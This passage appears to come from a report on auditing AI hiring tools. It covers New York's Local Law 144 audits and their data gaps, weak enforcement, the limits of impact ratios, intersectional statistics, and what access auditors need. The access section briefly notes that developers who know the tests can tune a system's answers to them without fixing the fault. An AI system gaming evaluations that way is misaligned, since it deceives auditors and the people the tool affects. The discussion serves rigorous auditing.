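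The more serious finding is that 83 per cent of the audits were missing some applicants' race or sex, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. When Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds for the ratios, 70 per cent had a possible lower limit below 0.8. Under a milder assumption, 28 per cent did. These figures measure how often a reader who sees a ratio above 0.8 cannot safely conclude that the true ratio is also above 0.8. They do not estimate how many tools discriminate.

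Even a complete set of data may come from other employers' hiring. An employer can rely on an audit that pools records from many companies if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool, even if the other companies were hiring for different kinds of jobs. Pooling can hide large disparities. Suppose one employer's use of a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, and another's advances 25 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. Each employer has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 1.0, which means equal selection rates. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that had posted it. Audits of HireVue's hiring tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington contained some identical results, probably because they drew on the same analysis.

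If an employer has too little data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. About 16 per cent of the reports did so. Test data can be informative if the real tool scores made-up applicants. But some auditors also made up the scores, using a random number generator in Python. The tool did not produce these scores, so the resulting ratios don't measure how it treats different groups. In another case, every group in the test data had exactly the same selection rate. DCWP has set no requirements for test data, to leave room for good practice to develop, and asks only that the summary explain where the data came from.

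Auditors did not all use the same formula. Because the most selected group is the benchmark, no impact ratio should exceed 1, but 54 per cent of the audits contained at least one that did. Most of these came from DCI Consulting Group, which combined results in a way that sometimes made a different group the benchmark. Gerchick and colleagues also could not find the date when the employer began using the tool in 86 per cent of the audits, although the law requires that date, or the type of job in 62 per cent.

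For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other practitioners in the second half of 2023, and their accounts help explain these gaps. Several had struggled to get data, because the law binds the employer while the vendor often holds the records. One said the city gave so little guidance on sampling that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", though that auditor and others said they would never do so. Some clients shared little data until the first results suggested a problem, and then gave full access, so a good first result may have had less scrutiny than a bad one.

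Practitioners also described auditors who guessed applicants' race or gender from their names, despite the city's ban. One client with no records of gender assumed that its applicants were half men and half women because the country's population is. Others collected no data on ethnicity or gender and believed that this made bias impossible. A tool can favour one group even if nobody records who belongs to it, for example by rewarding a hobby or a university that is more common in that group.

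### Employers that publish nothing

Most employers have posted no audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants about a tool.

The 95 per cent of employers for which Wright and colleagues found no audit may not all have been breaking the law, as the researchers acknowledge. An employer may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool does not "substantially assist" its decisions. It may also be looking for an auditor, have put the report on an obscure page, or have had an audit done and chosen not to publish it. An outsider cannot tell these cases apart, because whether the law applies depends on how much weight the company's recruiters give to a score. Wright and colleagues use the term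 "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

The legal definition that creates this uncertainty was disputed while the rules were being drafted. Groves and colleagues found that civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Vendors and employers wanted to keep the test, and the city kept it. Some of the researchers belonged to organisations that had submitted comments, so they were not neutral in the dispute, but their interviewees, who earned money from the law, complained about the same loophole.

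An employer with a bad audit result has good reason to decide that the law does not apply to it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for ignoring the law at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published impact ratio of 0.6 would help the other side's lawyers. If employers with low ratios tend to decide that they are exempt, the published audits will look better than hiring tools in general. Wright and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the high ratios in the reports they found. Because employers choose for themselves whether to be included, the published audits are not a sound basis for estimating how common bias is.

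Some of the missing audits have a more encouraging explanation. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) described New York employers that avoided AI hiring tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. Whether applicants gained depends on how fairly the recruiters who replaced the software treated them, and no law requires employers to audit that.

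### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review concluding that DCWP's first two years of enforcement had been ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential cases. DCWP had not used its own formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

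Nobody had fully investigated the 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison doesn't cover the much larger number that had published nothing.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's telephone line for public services, and 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that an operator advised one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Better call handling would help only a little, because applicants can't complain about an unaudited tool unless they know it was used,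 and an employer that skips the audit is likely to skip the notice to applicants too.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to focus on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions, better tracking of complaints, closer reviews of audits and more use of outside technical expertise. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Because the city declined to look further, its lack of evidence is a weak defence. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account of the reply is the more detailed one.

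The city may have become more active since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, reports that the DCWP has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine. Levine previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

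### What equal selection rates leave out

Applicants could have serious grounds for complaint even if every employer published an honest audit with complete data and every ratio was 1.0. Selection rates measure how many people a tool advances, but they don't measure whether those were the right people.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 in each group would do it well. A tool selects exactly the 50 suitable men, then chooses 50 women at random. Both groups have a selection rate of 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.0. Yet the tool rejects about half of the suitable women and none of the suitable men. An auditor would find this difference by comparing error rates, such as the share of suitable applicants rejected in each group, but Local Law 144 does not require that comparison.

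New York's audit requirement also does not call for evidence that the scores relate to the job. An employer that chose applicants by lottery would achieve excellent impact ratios. New York took the ratio from federal discrimination law, where it was only the start of an inquiry. If a test had an adverse impact, the employer could defend it by showing that it was job-related and consistent with business necessity, and most of the Uniform Guidelines' technical advice concerned how to show that.

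No imperfect tool can achieve equal selection rates, equal error rates, and scores that are equally reliable for each group if the groups differ in their base rate, meaning the share of applicants who would do the job well. Requiring all three at once is therefore not a workable remedy.

A little algebra proves it. Call a group's base rate p. Let t be the share of its suitable applicants whom the tool advances, and let v be the share of the advanced applicants who are suitable. Out of all the group's applicants, the proportion who are both suitable and advanced is p × t. The same people also make up a share v of everyone advanced, so p × t equals the selection rate times v. Rearranging gives:

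selection rate = p × t ÷ v

Suppose two groups contain different proportions of suitable people. If a tool selects the same proportion of the suitable people in each group, and the people it selects are equally likely to be suitable in both groups, its selection rates must differ. To make the rates equal, the tool has to miss more of the suitable people in one group or advance a less suitable set of people from the other.

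An accurate tool can fall below the four-fifths line when one group has a smaller share of suitable applicants. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A are suitable and 40 of 100 in group B. The tool has the same error rates in both groups, advancing 80 per cent of suitable applicants and 20 per cent of unsuitable ones. It advances 56 people from group A (48 suitable and 8 unsuitable) and 44 from group B (32 suitable and 12 unsuitable), so group B's impact ratio is 44/56, or 0.79. Of the applicants advanced, 86 per cent from group A are suitable, compared with 73 per cent from group B. If the employer lowered the cutoff for group B until the selection rates matched, the error rates would no longer be equal.

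Equal selection rates can still be a reasonable measure, because base rates are hard to know. Employers usually estimate them from past hiring, performance reviews or promotions. If managers have underrated people in group B for years, the records will show fewer suitable people in that group than there really are, and a tool can match those records perfectly while repeating the managers' prejudice. Deciding which comparison matters most for a given job, and how far to trust the records, takes human judgment. New York made that decision by writing one formula into its rules, but a tool that passes by that formula may still fail the other comparisons.

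The legally required calculations also omit age, disability and pregnancy, although applicants have long complained of discrimination on all three grounds. Nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues read included only the required calculations.

### The case for a narrow number

Defenders of the law can concede most of this and still have a good argument that selection rates, though cruder than error rates, leave less room for dispute about merit. An auditor can calculate selection rates by counting who applied and who advanced. Error rates also require knowing who would have done the job well, which nobody finds out about the applicants an employer turned away. The auditor would have to estimate it, using assumptions that the vendor could supply and few readers could check.

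A fixed formula also lets outsiders check the audits. The law requires employers to publish the number of applicants along with the ratios, so anyone can recalculate the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues did this and found tables in which the selection rate did not match the counts beside it. They could calculate bounds only because the law requires employers to disclose the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Most of the damaging evidence about Local Law 144 comes from documents that the law itself made public. Longer, more thoughtful reports in each auditor's own format might have told readers more about each tool, but they would have been much harder to compare.

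A published ratio can also help a rejected applicant begin to challenge the decision. One practitioner interviewed by Groves and colleagues said an audit could support a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation. Another said applicants would face an almost impossible burden of proof. Both may be right, since a low ratio can justify an investigation without proving discrimination. Some auditors saw modest benefits inside companies, such as a single document describing the system and staff who felt entitled to a say in how their employer used AI. One described the law as a bad first attempt that had to come before better ones.

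The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes different approaches in two other states. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and has required them to notify employees when they use AI. Connecticut will require notices from October 2027 and will let courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a claim, but it does not require a bias audit. Illinois has the clearer prohibition, but applicants there have no published selection rates to show that an employer may have broken it. Combining that prohibition with New York's published rates, which carry no consequences, would work better than either approach alone.

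The defence is strongest where the numbers are comparable. Pooled data, invented scores and inconsistent benchmarks weaken that defence, but most of these faults are easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues propose remedies that require no new theory of fairness: a public register, a standard machine-readable format, old audits that stay online, bounds for missing data, and measurements at the cutoffs employers actually use.

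Recent federal action also threatens comparability. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, rests on an unconstitutional reading of federal law. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former leaders of federal equal-employment agencies dispute this and argue that the opinion relies on a concurrence that only one Supreme Court justice signed. The law firm Ogletree reports that the EEOC has been preparing to rescind the guidelines, with a projected date of January 2027. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) stresses that employers could still be liable for disparate impact after that, because the liability does not depend on the guidelines. New York City's calculation would also remain, since the city wrote the impact ratio into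 its own rules, but 0.8 would no longer be the official benchmark for that ratio.

The group categories may be less legally secure than the formula. Local Law 144 doesn't list its own races and sexes but requires testing for the categories that employers must report to the EEOC each year on the EEO-1 form. In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to end that reporting (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). An employer could argue that once the change takes effect, there will be no "required" categories left to test. The city could answer that its law refers to the categories as they stood when the council passed it. It could also settle the matter by writing its own list, which would be a good moment to add age and disability.

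## Intersectional audits: checking combined groups

A hiring tool can select men and women at the same rate, and Black and white applicants at the same rate, while rejecting most Black women. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Crenshaw (1989) named the legal version of this problem intersectionality and argued that American courts overlooked harm to Black women because they examined race and sex one at a time.

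In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors* (1976), five Black women challenged the company's seniority-based layoffs. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a later recession. The court found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, although those women were white. It dismissed the race claim, suggesting that the women join another lawsuit, and refused to consider race and sex together. The judge feared that doing so would create new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination".

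Crenshaw acknowledged that other courts disagreed and held that federal employment law does protect Black women as a distinct group. An auditor who reports results by race and by sex, but not by the two combined, makes the first court's mistake. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, 100 from each of four groups, and a tool selects them as follows.

| | Men | Women | Selection rate by race |
|---|---|---|---|
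| White | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 50% |
| Black | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50% |
| Selection rate by sex | 50% | 50% | |

The impact ratio is 1.0 for sex and 1.0 for race. For Black women it is 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25, far below the four-fifths line. White men also have a ratio of 0.25, and they too would need a comparison of combined groups to prove it. Crenshaw noticed that white men who claim reverse discrimination also rely on a combination of race and sex, but she had found no court that rejected their claims for that reason.

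Real disparities rarely cancel out so completely. Still, the judge was right that the number of combinations grows quickly, which causes most of the practical difficulties in intersectional auditing.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known intersectional audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The products came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++.

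Buolamwini and Gebru first had to build a new set of test photographs because existing sets contained so few darker-skinned women. IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 people, had about 22. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from six countries with many women in parliament: Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist placed each face on a six-point scale of skin types, which the researchers divided into a lighter and a darker half. They used skin type rather than race because racial categories vary between countries and each covers a wide range of skin colours. About 270 people in the new set were darker-skinned women.

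All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7 per cent, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. A rate of 34.7 per cent among 270 women means more than 90 mistakes, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If the researchers had relied on the 22 darker-skinned women in IJB-A, the same rate would have had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

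The portraits were posed and evenly lit, so the products may well have made more mistakes on everyday photographs. The test also used only two genders because the companies' products offered only two. The researchers inferred each person's gender from their name, title and appearance.

In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing*. The three companies had all released new versions by then, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and found error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for darker-skinned women.

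This was not a controlled experiment, so the three companies might have improved their products without the audit. They also knew which photographs the researchers had used and could have tuned their software to do well on similar ones. But companies that the first audit had not named still had the fault, which makes publicity a likely cause of the repairs. The two studies are good evidence that a public audit can change products. Face-analysis software has changed a great deal since then, so the studies do not show how accurate it is today.

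Few auditors have followed the example of Gender Shades. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent bias audits mostly ignore combined groups. New York's hiring audits, such as Eightfold's from March 2026, are the main exception, but they compare selection rates rather than error rates, as Gender Shades did.

### Searching for the worst-treated group

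An auditor who suspects that a tool disadvantages Black women can count how many it selects, but one who doesn't know which combination to suspect has to search. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) studies how difficult that search is. Its opening example is a more extreme version of the table above, in which a tool selects every Black man, every white woman and nobody else.

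Nobody can demand equal treatment for every conceivable group. Any tool that makes mistakes is unfair to the group consisting of the people it misjudged. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule about protected characteristics can describe, such as "women over 50". They score each group like this:

unfairness = group's share of the population × difference between its selection rate and the overall rate

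In the table, Black women are a quarter of the applicants, and their selection rate is 30 percentage points below the overall rate of 50 per cent. Their score is therefore 0.25 × 0.30, or 0.075. The auditor sets a limit and must either find a group whose score exceeds it or report that there is none.

Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which computer scientists already knew to be hard. The task is to find a rule that predicts an outcome somewhat better than guessing, if one exists, without assuming that any rule predicts it perfectly.

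To see the connection, imagine trying to predict the tool's decisions from race and sex alone. The tool selects half of all applicants, so predicting "selected" for everybody is right 50 per cent of the time. Predicting "rejected" for Black women and "selected" for everyone else gives the right answer for 80 Black women, 80 Black men, 80 white women and 20 white men, which is 260 out of 400, or 65 per cent. Any group with a high unfairness score makes the decisions easier to predict in this way. The auditor can also use any rule that beats guessing to find a group with a high score, so a good method for one task is also good for the other.

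Auditing is therefore hard too. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can find an unfair group in every possible dataset in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This is true even for groups defined by simple combinations of yes-or-no characteristics.

This result concerns the worst case, and data about real applicants may be much easier to search. Developers routinely use methods such as logistic regression on learning problems that are hard in the worst case, often with good results. Because looking for unfair groups is equivalent to a learning problem of this kind, an auditor can use the same methods.

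Kearns and colleagues tried this on records of 1,994 American communities, using a model that predicted which ones had high rates of violent crime. One algorithm used regression to search for groups of communities, defined by 18 mostly racial characteristics, that the model wrongly labelled as high-crime unusually often or rarely. A second algorithm adjusted the model in response. The resulting versions ranged from a 12 per cent error rate with an unfairness score of 0.025 to a 21 per cent error rate with no unfairness that the search could find. Predicting low crime everywhere would have been wrong 30 per cent of the time. The search was therefore practical, but removing the unfairness it found made the model considerably less accurate.

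If such a search finds a mistreated group, anyone with the data can confirm the finding by counting, but if it finds none, the method may have missed one. Němeček and colleagues reduce this doubt with mixed-integer optimisation, which can keep searching until it has proved that no group in the data has a worse score. This could take extremely long in the worst case, but they note that the best software for such problems has become about 22 per cent more efficient each year, not counting gains from faster hardware.

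A laptop can count all the groups in an ordinary hiring audit in seconds. Two sexes, seven racial categories, two disability statuses and five age bands produce 431 groups, including those defined by only one, two or three of the characteristics. Computing time matters more when there are many characteristics, since 20 yes-or-no characteristics produce about 3.5 billion groups.

The unfairness score can understate harm to small minorities. Suppose a tool selects half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 1 per cent of them. The group's score is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. A group that makes up half the applicants gets the same score if its selection rate is one percentage point below the overall rate. Kearns and colleagues weight groups by size because rates for small groups are hard to estimate, but an auditor who relied on the score could treat the total exclusion of a small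 group as a minor problem.

### How large a group has to be

Another plaintiff in Crenshaw's article lost because the numbers were too small. In *Moore v Hughes Helicopters* (1983), a Black woman alleged that her employer discriminated in promotions. In the years in question, white men held more than 70 per cent of first-level supervisory jobs and Black women never held more than 2.2 per cent. The court would not let her represent women in general because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, so she had to prove her case with figures for Black women alone. Promoting two more of them would have brought the number up to what their share of the workforce implied, and the court decided that such a small shortfall did not prove discrimination.

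Auditors may be unable to show that a disparity in a small group is statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large the group must be at the usual 5 per cent level, which depends on the tool's overall rejection rate. If the tool rejects 30 per cent of everyone, six rejections in a group of ten are enough. If it rejects half, a group of ten needs nine rejections. If it rejects 90 per cent, the group must have at least 35 members, all of them rejected.

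If each applicant has a 90 per cent chance of rejection, the chance that all 35 members of a group are rejected is 0.9 to the power of 35, or about 2.5 per cent. That is the cutoff for finding a group disadvantaged in a test that allows a 5 per cent chance of error, split equally between finding disadvantage and finding favour. In a smaller group, even if everyone is rejected, the result could too easily be due to chance. Many jobs are more competitive and so require larger groups. A group needs about 70 members if the tool advances 5 per cent of applicants, and about 180 if it advances 2 per cent.

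Suppose an employer with 5,000 applicants wants results for every full combination of sex, race, disability and age. The categories above produce 2 × 7 × 2 × 5 = 140 groups, averaging about 36 people each. If the tool advances 10 per cent of applicants, an average group is barely large enough for the audit to distinguish the rejection of all its members from chance. If the tool advanced one of the 36, the group's selection rate would be 2.8 per cent, or 0.28 times the overall rate. But a tool that treated everyone alike would produce a result at least that bad about 11 per cent of the time.

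Real groups also vary greatly in size. Suppose half the applicants are women, 12 per cent are Black, 5 per cent are disabled and 20 per cent are in their fifties, and that these characteristics are unrelated. Only three of the 5,000 applicants would then be disabled Black women in their fifties. The employer would need about 60,000 applicants to have 36 in that group. New York's rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any category below 2 per cent of the data, so a group of average size in this example, at 0.7 per cent, could go unreported.

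A group needs at least 35 members for an auditor to detect the most extreme disparity. Suppose a tool advances 10 per cent of applicants overall but only 5 per cent of one group. An auditor would need roughly 240 members of that group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

A fixed threshold such as the four-fifths rule doesn't solve the problem, because it ignores group size. It can flag a small group by chance and miss a real disadvantage that affects thousands of people in a large one. Ferrara and colleagues trained models on two public datasets and flagged any group whose rate differed from everyone else's by more than 10 percentage points. In data about criminal defendants, this flagged some groups that were too small to support a conclusion, including one that was flagged in about half of 20 random splits of the same data. In census data about incomes, the threshold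 missed a large group with a smaller but statistically significant gap.

### Testing many groups at once

The more groups an auditor tests, the more false alarms to expect. If a tool treats everyone alike and the auditor runs 140 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the auditor should expect about seven false alarms. The chance of at least one is above 99.9 per cent. An unscrupulous auditor could test many groups and measures and publish only the convenient results. Ferrara and colleagues warn about selective reporting of measures and recommend publishing every measure tested.

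The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. With 140 groups, each disparity then has to be significant at about the 0.036 per cent level. This keeps the risk of any false alarm below 5 per cent, but it makes real disparities much harder to detect. In the example in which the tool rejects 90 per cent of applicants, a group whose members are all rejected now needs just over 80 members, instead of 35, for the disparity to be significant. A group of average size could not reach significance even if the tool rejected everyone in it.

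The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient because it limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the groups the auditor flags, rather than the chance of any false alarm. This helps when a tool disadvantages many groups, but if only one group is affected, its disparity generally has to pass nearly the same test as under Bonferroni.

Bayesian methods describe the uncertainty more directly. The auditor starts with a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each possible selection rate is before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. Ferrara and colleagues use this approach for small groups, with a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible. If a tool has advanced none of a group's n members, the upper end of the 95 per cent range for the group's true rate is:

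1 − 0.025^(1/(n + 1))

For 34 people this is just over 10 per cent, and for 35 it is 9.7 per cent, so the minimum is 35 when the overall selection rate is 10 per cent. If the tool advances one person out of 36, the range is about 0.7 to 14 per cent. The tool may be advancing hardly anyone from the group, or it may be favouring them slightly.

An auditor can narrow the range by using a more informative prior, such as one based on previous years' results. This makes sense if the tool and its applicants have changed little. But the prior influences the result more when the group is smaller, so a vendor could hide a disparity by choosing a prior in which every group does equally well. Auditors who use Bayesian methods should therefore publish their prior and show how much the result changes under a different one.

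*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) introduces a score called "significant excess", which counts only the part of a disparity that sampling error cannot explain. The score is based on a confidence interval, the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data. The excess is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. Suppose a group's selection rate is 12 percentage points lower than everyone else's. If the interval runs from 4 to 20 points lower, the excess is 4 points. If it runs from 27 points lower to 3 points higher, the excess is zero.

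Unlike a verdict of "significant" or "not significant", the score shows the size of the well-supported part of a gap. An auditor can also average the score over all groups to compare two models. However, the intervals used in the average are not corrected for multiple testing, so with many groups some of the excess will still come from chance.

Its developers also counted significant disparities separately, this time with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 borrowers, they used half the records to train a model and half to test it, then compared how often the model approved good borrowers in about 31 overlapping groups. On average, only 0.3 groups per test had a significant disparity. In a dataset of 4,966 criminal defendants, about 27 of 35 groups did. With only 500 borrowers in the credit test, many real gaps could have gone undetected, so the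 low count doesn't show that the credit model was fair. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that a real disparity in a small group can remain uncertified. The researchers work for Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, and any lender would benefit from a score that defaults to zero when there is too little data.

Suppose a tool advances 10 per cent of applicants overall but only 5 per cent of a certain group, and that the group has 36 members. An auditor will find a statistically significant disparity only if the tool rejects all 36, which has a probability of 0.95³⁶, or about 16 per cent. About five out of six such audits would therefore miss the disparity.

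An auditor needs even more data to show that a group is treated acceptably. Suppose the tool advances exactly 10 per cent of a group, the same as everyone else. To be reasonably sure that the group's true rate is at least 8 per cent, and so satisfies the four-fifths rule, the auditor needs about 860 members. Most combined groups will have too few people to tell whether there is a disparity. An audit report should include that finding, with the interval for each group, because readers can mistake a blank or a zero in a table for a sign that there is no disparity.

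Auditors can sometimes create the data they need instead of waiting for more applicants. Buolamwini and Gebru had enough darker-skinned women because they collected the photographs themselves. Similarly, the auditor of a hiring tool can submit thousands of invented applications that differ only in signs of race, sex, age or disability. Such a test can be as large as the auditor likes, and it isolates the effect of those signs. But it doesn't show how the tool treats real applicants, whose education and careers may also differ between groups.

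### What the law requires and permits

New York City's Local Law 144 is unusual in requiring published results for combined groups, but it covers only combinations of sex with race and ethnicity. An employer therefore has at most 14 combined groups to report, and an audit can meet the law without giving results for older women or disabled Black men. The Illinois and Connecticut laws on AI in employment do not require results for combined groups.

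The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but it does not specifically require results for combined groups. So a provider could compare men with women and one ethnic group with another, document both checks, and never look at ethnic-minority women separately.

A provider that wants to check combined groups needs to know which applicants belong to which groups. EU data protection law gives special protection to data about ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not to data about sex or age. To study older disabled women, for example, a provider needs specially protected data about disability as well as data about age and sex.

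The AI Act makes an exception for bias testing, and *Equality insights in the development of fairer high-risk AI systems* (Capellà i Ricart, 2025) sets out the conditions as lawmakers adopted them in 2024. Providers of high-risk systems may process specially protected data only as far as strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must record why other data would not work, limit access to authorised people bound by confidentiality, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026, so providers planning such a test now should use the amended text.

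These safeguards protect applicants, but they also make intersectional audits harder. Once the provider deletes the data, an outside auditor cannot repeat the test or check whether the correction worked for a group nobody had considered at first. Providers may also lack the data they are permitted to use, because applicants may decline to state their ethnicity or disability, and each extra question leaves fewer people with complete answers.

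Publishing the results also puts applicants' privacy at risk. If a table shows that an employer rejected all three disabled Black women in their fifties who applied, anyone who knows that one of them applied can tell that she was rejected. The employer can protect applicants by merging or withholding small groups in the published table, but then the public cannot see how the tool treated the groups most likely to be overlooked. Giving the full table to a regulator or auditor bound by confidentiality would be a reasonable compromise.

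### What a table of categories leaves out

Some critics would object to the table itself, however detailed it is. Crenshaw wrote that adding Black women to an existing way of analysing discrimination would not be enough on its own, because "the intersectional experience is greater than the sum of racism and sexism". She wanted people to rethink the whole framework, which a longer list of categories doesn't do.

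In the General Motors case, the company laid people off by seniority, and an auditor who compared Black women with white men hired on the same day might have found no difference. Black women lacked seniority because the company had earlier refused to hire them. Selection rates can also miss discrimination because they cover only people who applied. If an employer's reputation discourages Black women from applying, the few who do apply may still be selected at a high rate. Capellà i Ricart uses the term structural discrimination for unfair treatment embedded in laws, policies and entrenched practices, and much of it happens before a hiring tool receives an application.

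Categories can also hide the reason for a disadvantage. If a tool marks people down for career breaks, it may harm mothers, carers and people who have been seriously ill. A table of results by sex, race and age would show part of this harm, but not that career breaks caused it.

Němeček and colleagues concede that neglecting small groups makes the technical approach inadequate for dealing with intersectional bias, but reply that evaluating every group auditors can evaluate still has merit. The reply is good because the objection shows only that tables are insufficient. A count of General Motors' employees by race and sex together in 1963 would have shown no Black women. The court knew this in 1976 but had no way to account for it in its analysis, and a combined table would have provided one.

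Auditors therefore need to investigate how people come to apply, which traits the tool rewards, and whether the job requires those traits. Capellà i Ricart suggests that equality bodies, the public institutions that help victims of discrimination in EU countries, could advise providers on biases they might otherwise miss. Auditors can also interview rejected applicants and the recruiters who use the scores, and these interviews may be the best evidence available when a group has only three members.

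## Access and evidence: what an auditor must see to support a finding

To measure how often a hiring tool selects Black women, an auditor needs only the tool's decisions and the applicants' race and sex. Finding out why the tool rejects them, or checking that the vendor handed over the real decisions, takes more evidence. Companies usually control what auditors see, so they have a lot of influence over what an audit can establish.

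### What each kind of access can support

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the system, such as the scores behind its decisions. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while producing an answer). It also lets the auditor retrain the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, documents, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

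Outputs can establish what a system does with the inputs the auditor tried. If a tool consistently gives lower scores to invented CVs with women's names than to otherwise identical ones with men's names, that is good evidence of a fault. If the scores are the same, the tool may still penalise career breaks, which the auditor didn't test.

Scores show how close each decision was. If the cutoff is 50, an employer rejects applicants who score 49 and 3, but would accept the first if it lowered the cutoff slightly. An auditor who has the scores can recalculate selection rates at any cutoff. For a language model, the equivalent is the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that these probabilities let auditors measure a model's tendencies more accurately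 than sample answers do.

Access to a model's internals can support claims about what information the model represents and uses. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics. Sample conversations can only suggest that it doesn't. The evidence would be much stronger if nobody could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal. Retraining a model on a few examples can also bring back harmful abilities that the developer had trained it not to show.

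Training data can help explain a fault, for example by showing that a hiring tool learned from managers who favoured men. Documents are evidence of what the company knew, decided and promised. Logs record what the system did in real use and which version was running. Interviews with staff can reveal whether people follow written procedures, including whether recruiters ever overrule a score.

Auditors also need enough time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

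### Are outputs enough?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the system itself. An auditor who has only documents has to assume that the system matches them.

Casper and colleagues consider outputs useful but insufficient for a rigorous audit. A system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors can easily miss rare failures. White-box methods can use the model's internal calculations to find inputs likely to make it fail. Black-box results also depend on which inputs the auditor chooses, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

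Companies have reasons to prefer giving auditors more limited access. While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Their paper mainly surveys what deeper access makes possible, so it doesn't measure how much an auditor would gain from it in a given task.

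### Access, data and computing power

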